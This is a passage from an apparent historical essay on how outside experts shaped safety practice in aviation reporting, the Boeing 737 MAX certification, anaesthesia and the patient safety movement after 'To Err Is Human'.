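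Analysts may not contact other people to check a report. If a report suggests an urgent hazard, they send an alert without names to an organisation that can investigate and fix it. The Las Vegas report was the second to describe aircraft at 3,500 feet in places where that was too low. NASA told the FAA, which changed the procedures there.

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, with data to the end of 2023, acknowledges that the reporting system has no authority to correct anything directly, so the FAA, an airport or a manufacturer can ignore its alerts. The briefing also lists some alerts that worked. Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots would not mistake a closed area for a taxiway, and an FAA office arranged to correct two charts that disagreed about the direction of a holding pattern. Charles Billings, the physician among the system's founders, thought it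 was right for the system not to have the authority to make corrections. He argued that improvements raise questions of cost and feasibility that the people who run aviation must settle, and that a reporting system would lose its credibility if it took sides.

On the scale of integration used here, the outsiders have more than a service role because they hold standing posts and decide which hazards to raise. They can also refuse to give the FAA a name, whereas the psychologists at Wright Field had no comparable power over an altimeter. However, the outsiders have power only over the information, not over the remedy.

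### What the immunity covers

William Reynard had a law degree and a commercial pilot's licence. He joined NASA in 1976 as legal counsel for its Aviation Safety Reporting System and became the system's director in 1980. NASA's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996) credits him with helping to create the system's legal framework and with settling many disputes. He also volunteered as an arbitrator, which was useful practice for a job that placed him between a regulator and the people it could punish.

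Reynard distinguished two kinds of protection. "Use immunity" means that the FAA will not ask NASA for anything that could identify the people in a report and will not use the report as evidence against them. "Transactional immunity" protects a person from a penalty for the incident, even if the FAA hears about it from someone else.

If a pilot accidentally climbs above an assigned altitude and the FAA learns of it from radar, the agency can investigate and formally find that the pilot broke a rule. But it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if the pilot can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days. The current terms, in FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), also require that the FAA has not found another violation by that pilot in the previous five years. Violations that are deliberate or reveal a lack of competence get no waiver. Neither protection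 covers crimes or accidents.

The first version was much more generous because one report protected everyone involved in an incident. In March 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, announced that he would abolish the waiver and keep only the confidentiality. He told a congressional subcommittee that the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, and that the waiver had blocked another 116. He said at least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. Bond also thought the FAA already knew about most of the problems in the reports.

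The subcommittee's chairman, John Burton, examined the lost cases. About 28% had failed because the FAA did not ask NASA about them within the 45 days allowed, and he found faults in the FAA's equipment or procedures in another 40%. That left about a third, so Bond's problem was real but smaller than he claimed. NASA's staff found that only 175 of some 3,300 FAA enquiries in 1978 concerned an incident that someone had reported.

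Distrust made the dispute worse. The president of the pilots' union warned that nobody would give details of an incident and then let the FAA "build a case against him", although Bond's plan kept the reports confidential. Protection was not enough unless the people filing reports believed in it, and many pilots evidently did not distinguish between the two kinds of protection.

Under the compromise that took effect that July, the waiver protected only the person who filed the report. The FAA could now finish its investigation and record a violation. In return, the ban on using reports as evidence became a federal regulation, where before it had rested on an agreement between the agencies. Eisenbraun worried that the narrower waiver would change which incidents people reported. Reynard later concluded that the narrower waiver had probably saved the system, because the FAA would not have tolerated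 the broad version for long.

The number of reports supports Reynard. More than 5,000 a year were arriving before the change, and NASA received 2,568 in March 1996 alone. He considered use immunity essential but thought a system might manage without the waiver. Nobody has tested that here, since most pilots kept theirs. The near-collision scheme collapsed after losing its immunity, but the FAA itself collected those reports, which may also have contributed.

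It is hard to tell how many people report mainly to protect themselves. AOPA's article calls it a myth that most do, because about 42% of reports don't involve broken rules. But the other 58% do, and the people who filed them may have wanted to improve safety, avoid a penalty, or both.

### Studying error like a disease

Billings trained as a doctor at New York University and attended the School of Aviation Medicine while in the Air Force. According to Wesleyan University's *Charles E. Billings ’50* (2013), he then studied aviation and occupational medicine at Ohio State University and taught there for 15 years before joining NASA, where he became chief scientist at Ames. He brought a method from public health to NASA. Epidemiologists study how a disease is distributed in a population, look for groups where it is more common than chance would explain, and try to find out why.

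In *Application of the Epidemiological Model in Studying Human Error in Aviation*, Cheaney and Billings treat error the way epidemiologists treat disease. Environmental conditions can make people more likely to err, just as they can make them more likely to fall ill. An error may then lead to an accident, cause a disturbance or be corrected without harm, depending on circumstances and on whether anyone intervenes. Accident files held too few cases for this kind of study and often didn't explain the errors, so NASA needed data on a large number of errors that people had survived.

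Cheaney and Billings give the example of a copilot who had got up at 2.30 in the morning for a five o'clock departure. Near the destination, the captain descended too slowly. The copilot, distracted by turbulence and weather, mentioned the required altitude once or twice and assumed the captain would reach it. They crossed the point several thousand feet too high, and the controller told them they had come too close to a departing aircraft.

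The analysts divided this into seven events, starting with the work schedule and ending with the conflict with the other aircraft. Fatigue and the failure to monitor the descent came in between. Each event helped to cause the next, but the chain could have stopped at any of them. A tired crew doesn't always make a mistake, and there might have been no other aircraft at the altitude they wrongly flew through. Because the database stored the events separately, a researcher could retrieve every report that mentioned fatigue, whatever had happened afterwards.

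Like the survey by Fitts and Jones, however, the database includes only errors that someone chose to report, and it doesn't record how many opportunities there were to make them. Among the reports then in the database, 149 involved an instruction to cross a point at a given altitude, 17 involved crew fatigue and 5 involved work schedules. We can't conclude from these counts that altitude instructions caused more trouble than fatigue, because controllers tell pilots when their altitude is wrong, but a tired pilot may not recognise fatigue or think it worth mentioning.

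Reports across the whole system have the same limit. They are good evidence that a hazard exists but poor evidence of how common it is. Monthly reports rose from about 400 in the early days to 8,841 in 2023, without a matching rise in the danger of flying. Yearly reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic cut air traffic. NASA warns that voluntary reports are not a representative sample of incidents, "although they are sometimes treated as such", and the FAA advises against using them to determine trends.

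By its twentieth anniversary in April 1996, the system had processed more than 338,000 reports, issued more than 2,500 alerts and, according to NASA, never violated a reporter's confidentiality. NASA was assessing its own record, but the FAA has said the same about NASA's management, and the pilots' organisations on the advisory committee would have had every reason to publicise a breach. Nobody can say how many lives the system has saved. Reynard thought it reasonable to believe it had prevented accidents, but admitted that a "non-event" is impossible to document.

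Reynard died five days before the anniversary. The system continued, and Connell, who had trained as a nurse and then worked as a psychologist and statistician, directed it for much of her career. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) gives totals of over 2.3 million reports and more than 8,150 alerts.

### The copilot who should have spoken up

The tired copilot regretted not having "bugged" the captain more about the altitude. Both pilots knew the altitude they were supposed to reach, so a better altimeter would not have helped. The problem was how they interacted. The copilot had a doubt but raised it only gently with the higher-ranking captain, who did not act on it.

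Crew resource management is training for this kind of problem. Pilots practise sharing information, dividing the work, questioning decisions and listening when a junior colleague objects. The captain still decides, but is supposed to use everything the crew knows. The wartime specialists had mostly studied one person with a set of controls, but rank, persuasion and small-group behaviour are subjects for social psychologists. Robert Helmreich, a social psychologist at the University of Texas, studied pilots' attitudes to command and teamwork and became one of the best-known researchers in the new field.

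Some pilots resented the early courses, which could feel like an attempt to correct their personalities or weaken the captain's authority. Later courses focused more on specific cockpit tasks and on catching errors before they did harm. Pilots found these easier to accept because they could regard monitoring and briefing as flying skills.

NASA says that the reporting system was key to developing this training around 1979. It also credits the system with a considerable part in the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation during critical phases of flight, and in the more recent decision to rename the "pilot not flying" the "pilot monitoring". These claims, made in an anniversary newsletter, are hard to assess because other researchers were working on the same problems. The reports certainly supply teaching material, and NASA's collection of cases on crew resource management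 was among its ten most downloaded in 2023.

Those cases can't show whether the training works. Crews who have learned to recognise poor communication may report more of it even as their communication improves. Accidents are also too rare for most airlines to detect a change in their accident rate after a course, and airlines bought safer aircraft and better warning systems during the same years. A fairer test would put trained and untrained crews through the same simulated emergency and have observers who didn't know which crews were trained count the errors each crew caught. Questionnaires showing that pilots view teamwork more favourably after training are weaker evidence, since the copilot in the report probably favoured it too.

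Hospitals have not waited for a final answer before drawing on this training. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) lists teamwork methods based on it, along with non-punitive reporting, among the aviation practices that hospitals have widely adopted.

### Assumptions about pilots in the Boeing 737 MAX

Reports and training deal with aircraft already in service. Certification, the regulator's formal approval of a design, comes earlier, and the regulator can refuse it. In 2013 the FAA added a rule that equipment in large airliners must suit the crew's tasks and, as far as practicable, help the crew manage the errors they can be expected to make. Fitts could only recommend this to engineers, but manufacturers now had to satisfy a regulator that they had done it. Meeting the rule's aim still depended on someone correctly predicting what a crew would do.

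The Boeing 737 MAX had software, called MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. Boeing wrongly predicted that if MCAS activated by mistake, pilots would recognise a familiar kind of fault and counter it within seconds. A false sensor reading also set off a stall warning and made the speed and altitude displays disagree. Boeing's simulator tests of the fault had left out those distractions, and Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals.

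On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air crew in Indonesia encountered the fault, switched off the motor that was pushing the nose down and landed safely. Their written report omitted the stall warning and what they had done to regain control. The next morning another crew took off in the same aircraft and crashed. As with Flight 514, one crew had survived the problem and the next did not learn enough about it, although this time both crews worked for the same airline. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019 after a similar failure. The two accidents killed 346 people.

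In December 2020, the US Congress passed a reform that requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and to use realistic assumptions in their safety assessments about how quickly pilots respond. Manufacturers must now justify those assumptions, and human factors specialists are the people equipped to test them. The law does not guarantee that these specialists can overrule an engineer or delay a delivery.

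Congress also told the FAA to require aircraft manufacturers to have safety management systems, which are formal procedures for finding and controlling hazards. The FAA's 2024 rule includes a confidential channel for employees to report hazards, but the reports go straight to the employer, without an intermediary like NASA. Two decades earlier, NASA had pointed out that a company with such a closed system may be tempted to suppress a report that makes it look bad, and that other companies may never hear of the danger.

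## Why did anaesthesia take in outsiders before the rest of medicine?

Anaesthetists, the doctors who keep patients unconscious and breathing during surgery, were using methods from aviation about twenty years before most of medicine took an interest. They had stronger reasons than other doctors to accept outside help. Gaba (2000) pointed out in *Anaesthesiology as a model for patient safety in health care* that anaesthesia is dangerous but has no therapeutic benefit of its own. When a healthy person never wakes up from a minor operation, it is hard to blame the disease.

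Anaesthesia also resembles controlling a machine. An anaesthetist adjusts gas flows and a ventilator, watches displays, and has to act quickly when something changes. David Gaba, an anaesthetist at Stanford, notes that the specialty attracted people with engineering backgrounds, who looked to aviation and other hazardous industries for models of safety. Webster (2002) argued, however, that a patient connected to a machine can fail in many more ways than an aircraft can, which would make anaesthesia less predictable than flying. Webster took this as a further reason to redesign the equipment and stop relying on vigilance.

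Anaesthetists were also under financial pressure. *The American Society of Anesthesiologists Closed Claims Project* (Cheney, 1999) reports that in the early 1980s they made up 3% of insured American doctors but accounted for 11% of the money paid for injuries to patients. The magazine Medical Economics puts their average malpractice premium in 1985 at $18,112, about 59% more in real terms than they were paying twenty years later. The public was worried too. In 1982 a television programme projected that 6,000 patients would die or suffer brain damage under general anaesthesia that year. Cooper (2007) recalls in *The APSF* that many patients who arrived for surgery the day after the broadcast asked whether their anaesthetist would use an oxygen analyser, and that in most cases the answer was probably no.

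Doctors in other specialties wanted lower premiums too, and many hoped to get them through laws limiting lawsuits. The leaders of anaesthesia decided that anaesthetists also had to injure fewer patients. By then they had some idea where to start, because an engineer had been studying anaesthetists' mistakes since the 1970s.

### An engineer in the operating theatre

Jeffrey Cooper worked in a bioengineering unit inside the anaesthesia department of Massachusetts General Hospital. A young anaesthetist took him into operating theatres and showed him what was wrong with accepted practice. Cooper then borrowed the critical-incident technique from John Flanagan, who had set up the US Army's wartime aviation psychology programme. Researchers using the technique ask people to describe specific occasions when something went wrong or nearly did, then look for patterns, as Fitts and Jones did in their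 survey of pilots.

*Preventable anesthesia mishaps* (Cooper, Newbower and colleagues, 1978) describes 359 preventable incidents, collected from 47 interviews with senior and trainee anaesthetists at one teaching hospital. It attributes 82% to human error and 14% to equipment failure, while the other 16 incidents fitted neither category. The most frequent incidents were disconnections in the tubing that carries gas to the patient, followed by accidental changes in gas flow and swapped syringes.

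Cooper's group counted an incident only if an anaesthetist had clearly departed from accepted practice or a piece of equipment had stopped working normally, so nearly every case was either human error or equipment failure. The 82% figure compares those two categories and doesn't measure the share of all anaesthetic deaths caused by human error. The group also blamed equipment design for many of the human errors. Like the pilots who raised their wheels on the runway, an anaesthetist who turns the wrong gas control has made a mistake that a different control might have prevented.

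Evidence from one hospital was also limited. Anaesthetists there who took over from a colleague during an operation often discovered a problem, but early results from a second hospital showed that handovers caused as many incidents as they uncovered. *An analysis of major errors and equipment failures in anesthesia management* (Cooper, Newbower and Kitz, 1984), a larger study, drew more than 1,000 incidents from interviews with 139 people, this time including nurse anaesthetists. It suggested sorting incidents by what might have prevented them.

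In at least a third of the incidents Cooper's group studied, the anaesthetist was paying full attention but made some other mental error, according to APSF's *From the Literature*, a review in an anaesthesia safety newsletter. Mishaps had usually been blamed on inattention, but telling these anaesthetists to be more careful would not have helped.

During the 1980s, manufacturers fitted anaesthesia machines with a device that stops the user from accidentally shutting off the oxygen, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) developed a procedure for checking a machine before use. Both dealt with the kinds of problem Cooper's interviewees had described, though engineers had been working on such devices anyway, including gas connectors that fit only the right supply. *Closed claims' analysis* (Metzner, Posner and colleagues, 2011) found that machines, ventilators, breathing circuits and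 gas supplies together accounted for only 1% of malpractice claims over injuries since 1990.

Some of Cooper's colleagues resented the research. He told Massachusetts General Hospital that a few people saw him as "an engineer telling physicians what to do", and that he never got large grants. He credits the head of the department, Richard Kitz, with letting him pursue his ideas. Cooper was in effect embedded, because he had a standing post and framed his own question, but this arrangement depended heavily on Kitz's protection.

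Anaesthetists adopted the interviews more readily than the habit of reporting. *Near Miss Identification and Reporting in Perioperative Anesthesia Care*, a recent survey by Hannan, Matyal and Zucco at one American centre, found that 98% of respondents had encountered a near miss but only 43% said that such events were reported. Only 49 people replied, about one in six of those asked.

### Turning lawsuits into data

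The lawsuits that worried anaesthetists also produced unusually full records. When a patient sues, lawyers question the people involved, experts review the care, and the insurer keeps it all in one file with the hospital notes and the cost of the settlement. In 1984 Ellison Pierce, then president of the American Society of Anesthesiologists, started several safety programmes, including the Closed Claims Project, which studies these files once the cases are closed.

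Practising anaesthetists visit insurers' offices and complete a standard form for each claim. They record what happened and in what order, how badly the patient was injured, whether the care was adequate and what the insurer paid. The project keeps no names of patients, doctors, hospitals or companies. By 2011 it had collected 8,954 claims.

Lawyers and insurers thus contributed to anaesthesia research mainly by supplying files. They had assembled the files to settle claims, and anaesthetists reused them to look for patterns of injury. The files were boundary objects in a fairly strict sense, because a standardised form carried their contents from one group to the other. Supplying them gave the lawyers no say over what counted as safe care.

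The files are most useful for studying events that a single hospital would hardly ever see. Among the first 900 claims, reviewers found 14 young, healthy patients whose hearts suddenly stopped during spinal anaesthesia. Their doctors responded appropriately, yet six patients died and the other eight suffered permanent brain damage. The project's researchers suspected that chest compressions had sent too little blood to the brain, and recommended giving adrenaline early. Later case reports supported early drug treatment.

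The project also found a much larger pattern of breathing problems. Caplan, Posner and colleagues (1990) reported in *Adverse respiratory events in anesthesia* that 522 of 1,541 claims involved breathing, and that 85% of those patients had died or suffered brain damage. Often the patient had received too little air, or the anaesthetist had put the breathing tube into the gullet instead of the windpipe. Reviewers judged that better monitoring could have prevented 72% of these injuries. However, they knew how each case had ended, and people tend to judge care more harshly when they know the patient died. Cheney, who directed the project, considered agreement between reviewers acceptable, but Metzner and colleagues list poor agreement as one of the project's weaknesses.

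Who sues matters even more, because some injured patients never make a claim and some people claim without any apparent injury. Severe injuries are over-represented because they can bring more money. Nobody knows how many anaesthetics the insured doctors gave, so researchers can't calculate the risk of anaesthesia from the files. NASA's aviation reports also lack this denominator, but their bias is nearly the opposite, since they come from people who survived and chose to write. A claim also takes about five years to close, so the files are a slow way to find out whether a new practice works.

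### Rivals on one board

Kitz lectured on Cooper's findings at the Royal College of Anaesthetists, and Cecil Gray, a British professor in the audience, said the findings warranted an international meeting. Kitz, Pierce and Cooper organised it in Boston in 1984, with 50 invited participants. Pierce had the idea for the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation at that meeting, and the foundation opened in late 1985. The anaesthetists' society gave $100,000, which was matched by gifts from the manufacturer Ohmeda and the foundation of another manufacturer, Puritan Bennett.

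Stoelting's *APSF History* lists anaesthetists, nurses, equipment and drug makers, regulators, risk managers, attorneys, insurers and engineers among the foundation's 40 board members. Three nurse anaesthetists joined despite political differences between their profession and the doctors. Because the foundation was separate from the doctors' society, it could discuss accidents openly and bring together people who disagreed about money. It recruited Arthur Keats, an experienced researcher who doubted that anyone could do credible work on safety, to set up its system for judging research grants. Cooper says they wanted him "to be sure we didn't fool ourselves".

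The grant programme spent about $1.5 million in its first 13 years, which led directly or indirectly to 159 publications. Gaba thinks the people mattered more than the papers, because a researcher could now make a career of patient safety. He was the foundation's secretary when he wrote this, so he was not a neutral judge, but the lack of such careers is a common reason outsiders leave a field.

Having manufacturers on the board was useful because they could change the machines, but it also created a conflict of interest. The foundation campaigned strongly for two monitors. The pulse oximeter, a clip usually worn on a finger, estimates how much oxygen the blood is carrying. The capnograph measures carbon dioxide in exhaled breath, which shows whether the breathing tube is in the windpipe. Manufacturers stood to profit if every operating theatre needed such devices.

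The foundation could not require anyone to buy the two monitors. A committee at Harvard's hospitals wrote the first monitoring standards, and the anaesthetists' society adopted an expanded version nationally in 1986. The standards required, for example, that a qualified anaesthetist stay with the patient throughout and monitor breathing and the heart's electrical activity. Later versions added the two monitors. Cheney writes that the claims files were the only substantial national evidence for these additions when the society was considering them.

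According to *The Evolution of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Movement in America* (2021), the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, the American Society of Anesthesiologists' safety and standards committees, and the Closed Claims Project had many of the same leaders. Lawyers and engineers at the foundation could therefore influence the society's standards through colleagues who also sat on its committees. They shared authority over the foundation's work with doctors, but doctors kept jurisdiction over anaesthesia.

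### The simulator as a trading zone

The foundation's grants also helped bring realistic patient simulators into anaesthesia in the late 1980s. Gaba, who developed one at Stanford, placed a mannequin in a re-created operating theatre with real equipment and colleagues to talk to. The instructor could stage a rare emergency and let a trainee's mistake run its full course, whereas with a real patient a more experienced doctor would have to step in.

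A simulator works as a trading zone because people from several disciplines can use the same session without agreeing on its purpose. An engineer can see where the equipment misleads its user, a psychologist can give several teams the same emergency and compare their decisions, and anaesthetists can practise. They can all argue over the same recording. Part of their common language came from crew resource management, which anaesthetists adapted for crisis training. The exchange also became commercial in 1992, when Gaba licensed the technology to CAE-Link, a maker of flight simulators, and received royalties.

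The training's effect on patient safety is less certain. In 2000 Gaba wrote that only a tiny minority of anaesthetists had access to advanced simulation. Haerkens, Jenkins and van der Hoeven (2012), in *Crew resource management in the ICU*, found no evidence from intensive care that aviation-style team training had improved safety, though they considered it promising.

Before 1999, some human factors specialists were "embedded within departments" of anaesthesia and worked alongside clinicians, according to Neuhaus, Grawe and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of "To Err Is Human" on patient safety in anesthesiology*. The University of Chicago's anaesthesia department, for instance, had a Cognitive Technologies Laboratory, which mapped the conflicting goals an anaesthetist has to balance. If a patient has heart disease, low blood pressure reduces the heart's work, but high blood pressure helps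 supply the heart muscle with oxygen. After a bad outcome, an investigator can always find a goal that the anaesthetist neglected and call that neglect an error. The laboratory's researchers argued that investigations usually stop there and nobody learns anything.

But its director, Richard Cook, was a doctor, and his collaborator David Woods worked at Ohio State University. Gaba describes a similar arrangement across the specialty. Academic anaesthetists who had learned human factors methods did much of the research, and their work then attracted well-known outsiders. *Anesthetic mishaps* (Gaba, Maxwell and DeAnda, 1987), for example, applied the sociologist Charles Perrow's account of accidents to anaesthesia. Perrow had argued that accidents are likely where a system's parts interact in complex ways and a failure in one quickly affects the others. Three years later, the foundation and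 the FDA held a workshop for anaesthetists and specialists in human error.

Doctors who learn another discipline can use it every day and are harder to dismiss than engineers. But they can decide they no longer need outsiders. Neuhaus and colleagues conclude from a citation study that anaesthetists' collaborations with outside safety researchers gradually declined after 2000.

### How far did deaths fall?

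Stoelting, a former president of the foundation, credits the safety movement with a 10- to 20-fold reduction in deaths and catastrophic injuries among healthy patients having routine anaesthetics. Figures in an influential national report of 1999 imply a 40- to 60-fold fall in deaths, from 2 per 10,000 anaesthetics in the 1980s to about 1 per 200,000 or 300,000.

In *Anesthesia safety*, Lagasse (2002) examined the studies behind such claims and found that they had counted different things. The only published rate as low as 1 in 200,000 covered only deaths during surgery that reviewers blamed solely on anaesthesia, in patients who were healthy or mildly ill. Earlier studies often included sicker patients, later deaths, or deaths to which anaesthesia had merely contributed. Lagasse also analysed 184,472 anaesthetics given at two university hospital networks between 1992 and 1999. The death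 rate in these records depends greatly on the definition used.

| Deaths counted | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All deaths during the procedure or within two days | 347 | 1 in 532 |
| Those to which an error by anaesthesia staff contributed | 14 | 1 in about 13,000 |
| Those to which such an error contributed in a major way | 4 | 1 in about 46,000 |
| Major contribution, patient healthy or mildly ill, legal action followed | 1 | 1 in about 127,000 |

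The last rate uses only the 126,711 anaesthetics given to healthy or mildly ill patients. Comparing an old figure of the second kind with a new one of the fourth would show a tenfold improvement that never happened. Lagasse concluded that the rate of anaesthesia-related deaths had stayed fairly stable for decades, at about 1 in 13,000, and that the evidence did not support the famous decline.

Cooper and Gaba replied in the same journal that it was "no myth" that anaesthesia is a model for addressing patient safety. That claim is easier to defend than a numerical one, because a specialty can be a model for how to tackle a problem without having solved it. Two years earlier, Gaba had conceded that the overall improvement might be smaller than the figures for healthy patients suggested, and had called the glass "only half full".

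Lagasse makes a strong case that the fall in deaths was smaller than claimed, but a weaker one that nothing changed. Anaesthetists now accept older and sicker patients whom their predecessors might have turned away, so a stable death rate could hide a real improvement. His own data included only 14 deaths, too few to reveal a moderate trend. The malpractice files suggest some progress. Death and brain damage made up 56% of claims in the 1970s and 31% in the early 1990s, though the share would also have fallen if more people had sued over minor injuries. Cheney thought the drop in premiums implied fewer severe injuries overall. OpenAnesthesia's *ASA Closed Claims*, updated in April 2026, says only that brain injury and death due to anaesthesia care appear to be slowly decreasing.

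### Monitors, drugs, standards or outsiders?

The evidence is strongest for the monitors. After they came into use, claims for inadequate ventilation fell, and claims for tubes misplaced in the gullet almost disappeared. Claims for difficult intubation, in which the anaesthetist struggles to place the tube, stayed roughly constant. A monitor should not affect those, so they serve as a crude comparison group. Still, the files can't prove that the monitors caused the change, and Gaba wrote in 2000 that no study had been large enough to show that monitors improved outcomes.

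The effects of standards and monitors are hard to separate because the standards required anaesthetists to use the monitors. Newer drugs were also easier to control and had fewer dangerous side effects, and trainees spent longer learning the job. Liu and Larson (2022), in *Patient Safety During Anesthesia*, credit drugs, technology and human factors research together, but nobody has estimated how much each contributed. Simulators can have had little effect on deaths before 2000 because hardly any anaesthetists had trained on them by then.

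Stoelting defends making many changes at once because he thinks small, sensible measures add up to a large improvement, and requiring proof for each may delay useful technology. The foundation's policy is to prefer whatever looks safer until someone shows that an alternative is equally safe. This is reasonable when a measure is cheap and the danger is death, but researchers then cannot tell which measures worked.

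The outsiders' contribution is the hardest to isolate because much of it went into things that now look purely technical or medical. The Japanese engineer Takuo Aoyagi invented the pulse oximeter, but *Tribute to Dr. Takuo Aoyagi, inventor of pulse oximetry* attributes its adoption partly to the human engineering of a later model, the Nellcor N-100. It argues that Japanese manufacturers fell behind because they paid too little attention to the device's users.

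## Did medicine as a whole absorb safety science after 1999?

When anaesthetists met in Boston in 1984 to discuss their mishaps, nobody had a recent, reliable figure for how often hospital treatment in general injured patients. The figure came out of a dispute about malpractice lawsuits, which had been rising for years. Critics argued that suing doctors was an inefficient way to compensate patients or deter bad care. Others defended the lawsuits, but neither side had much data.

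### Counting injuries for a legal argument

The Harvard Medical Practice Study was designed to supply the data. Its team included physicians, lawyers and a statistician, and Troyen Brennan, who led the first paper, had degrees in medicine and law. *Incidence of Adverse Events and Negligence in Hospitalized Patients* (Brennan, Leape and colleagues, 1991) took its two main concepts from personal injury law. An "adverse event" was an injury that was caused by medical treatment, not the disease, and that lengthened the hospital stay or left the patient disabled at discharge. "Negligence" was care below the standard expected of physicians in their community.

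The team drew a random sample of 31,429 records from the 2.7 million patients who left New York hospitals in 1984. Nurses and records analysts screened the records and passed about a quarter to doctors. Two doctors independently reviewed each of these and rated their confidence that treatment had caused an injury. A supervising physician settled disagreements. The team estimated that 3.7% of hospital stays involved an adverse event and that about 28% of those events were due to negligence. That meant 98,609 injuries statewide that year, which contributed to 13,451 deaths.

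A second team re-reviewed the records from two hospitals to check the first team's judgements. The two reviews agreed in 89% of cases about adverse events and in 93% about negligence. But negligence was rare, so reviewers who nearly always answered "no" would agree most of the time by chance. The kappa statistic corrects for this, with 0 meaning no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.61 for adverse events and 0.24 for negligence, so doctors agreed fairly well on whether treatment had hurt somebody but much less well on whether anyone was at fault.

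That is awkward for a court, but it is also a good reason to study injuries without first deciding whom to blame. *Relation between malpractice claims and adverse events due to negligence* (Localio, Lawthers and colleagues, 1991) then matched the same records with the state's malpractice claims, while one member of the team turned to studying injuries apart from blame.

### Leape and the word "error"

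Leape (1991) reported that 58% of the adverse events involved an error in managing the patient. According to *Still Not Safe* (Wears and Sutcliffe, 2019), a critical history of the patient safety movement, Leape's paper was the only one of the study's four to describe the problem as error.

Lucian Leape, a physician at the Harvard School of Public Health, has recalled going to the medical library in 1989 to find out how to prevent errors. He found little beyond advice to be more careful. A librarian asked whether he had looked in the social sciences or engineering, and hundreds of references came up. The psychologist James Reason, who influenced him most, distinguished active failures, such as a nurse's miscalculation of a dose, from latent failures, such as a ward so full of interruptions that somebody was bound to miscalculate. Reason also pictured an organisation's defences as slices of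 Swiss cheese, with holes that vary in size and position over time. An accident happens when the holes in all the slices briefly line up.

In *Error in Medicine*, Leape (1994) brought these ideas to doctors and argued for a systems approach, which explains an error by the conditions that produced it. He recommended that hospitals rely less on staff memory, make information easier to find, standardise routine processes and build in checks at critical steps. A hospital could do all of this without hiring a psychologist. The journal's editor expected the paper to anger doctors and scheduled it for the week before Christmas so that fewer reporters would notice.

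Early in 1995 the public learned that Betsy Lehman, a health reporter at *The Boston Globe*, had died from an overdose of chemotherapy, and that a surgeon in Florida had amputated Willie King's wrong leg. Doctors' organisations had been campaigning for limits on malpractice suits, and Wears and Sutcliffe write that these cases ended the campaign. A conference on medical error followed, intended to help medicine "get on the right side of the issue", with Leape and Reason as the main speakers. The American Medical Association then founded the National Patient Safety Foundation. Safety scientists from outside medicine contributed substantially to a second, larger conference, so in the late 1990s medicine seemed to be starting to accept them.

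### How the report reached 98,000 deaths

On 29 November 1999 two American evening news programmes led with a leaked report from the Institute of Medicine, a national advisory body. The report, *To Err is Human* (2000), estimated that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans in hospital each year. According to Hopkins Medicine's *Catch and Correct* (2020), the news reached more than 100 million people within a week.

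The higher figure comes from applying the Harvard study's rates to the 33.6 million admissions to American hospitals in 1997. If 3.7% of those patients suffered an adverse event, 13.6% of the events were fatal and 58% of them involved an error, the result is just over 98,000 deaths. The lower figure comes from a similar study in Colorado and Utah, where fewer patients were injured and a smaller share of them died.

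The multiplication assumes that the whole country in 1997 resembled New York in 1984, and that fatal injuries involved error as often as minor ones did. It also counts every death to which an injury contributed, including those of people who were already very ill. The Physician Insurer's *Institute of Medicine Report* (2000) questioned the figures and pointed out that the same group of researchers had produced both. Malpractice insurers had an interest in a lower number, but the point about the shared source is correct. The true number could also be higher. Leape and Berwick (2005), in *Five Years After To Err Is Human*, cited an estimate that hospital-acquired infections alone, most of them preventable, killed more than 90,000 Americans a year.

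The report called for a 50% cut in errors within five years. It also recommended that Congress fund a patient safety centre within AHRQ, the federal health care research agency, with $30 million to $35 million a year at first, rising to at least $100 million. AHRQ received $50 million for patient safety in the 2001 fiscal year. Leape and Berwick, two leaders of the movement, thought this tiny compared with the $28 billion budget for medical research, but enough to bring hundreds of new investigators into the field. In 2004 the government earmarked almost all of the money for studies of information technology. This left little for research on teamwork, fatigue or the organisation of wards, which had been supported for about three years.

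### The argument of *Still Not Safe*

Robert Wears was an emergency physician and Kathleen Sutcliffe studies organisations, so their book is the kind of collaboration they recommend. They describe patient safety as a reform movement that the health care industry has captured.

Wears and Sutcliffe argue that during the twentieth century, control of medical work passed from individual doctors to managers, many of them clinicians themselves, who believed in finding the one best way to do each task. The patient safety movement then recast harm as "error". Wears and Sutcliffe think the word caught on because it seemed to answer four questions at once: what happened, how to prevent it, whether anyone broke a rule, and why the patient had to suffer.

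In Wears and Sutcliffe's account, safety scientists were involved in patient safety only briefly. Their ideas made improvement look possible, but after 1999 politicians wanted quick results, and the programmes that followed displaced the scientists. The medical profession also wanted to deal with the problem internally. Wears and Sutcliffe conclude that the conditions that made patient safety popular also made it ineffective by excluding the people who knew most about accidents. Four reports in 2015 found that the patient safety movement had accomplished little, then recommended much the same changes as the 1999 report.

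As a remedy, they propose an equal partnership with safety scientists, which would be shared authority on the scale used here. They consider this the least likely of four possible futures. In the other three, the movement hardens into bureaucracy, which they say is already happening, takes a new name, or dies out.

### Who kept control?

Some of the best support for the claim about control comes from within the movement. Leape and Berwick blamed slow progress partly on doctors' attachment to their autonomy and their dislike of outsiders' attempts to improve medical practice. In *Disturbing the Doxa of Patient Safety* (2018), Travaglia suspected that doctors later embraced patient safety to control it. The World Health Organization's first patient safety curriculum guide, in 2009, was for medical schools, although the world has more than twice as many nurses as doctors. A guide for the other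 professions followed in 2011. Travaglia was replying to an essay by Russell Mannion and Jeffrey Braithwaite. They answered in *Where is Patient Safety Research and Practice Heading?* (2018) that they shared the concern but were not sure how anyone could equalise power in such a hierarchical system.

But "medicine kept control" treats managers and clinicians as one group, although their interests differ. Wears and Sutcliffe themselves say that talk of error strengthened managers and weakened clinicians' traditional authority. In Abbott's terms, doctors lost part of their jurisdiction, though not to psychologists or engineers.

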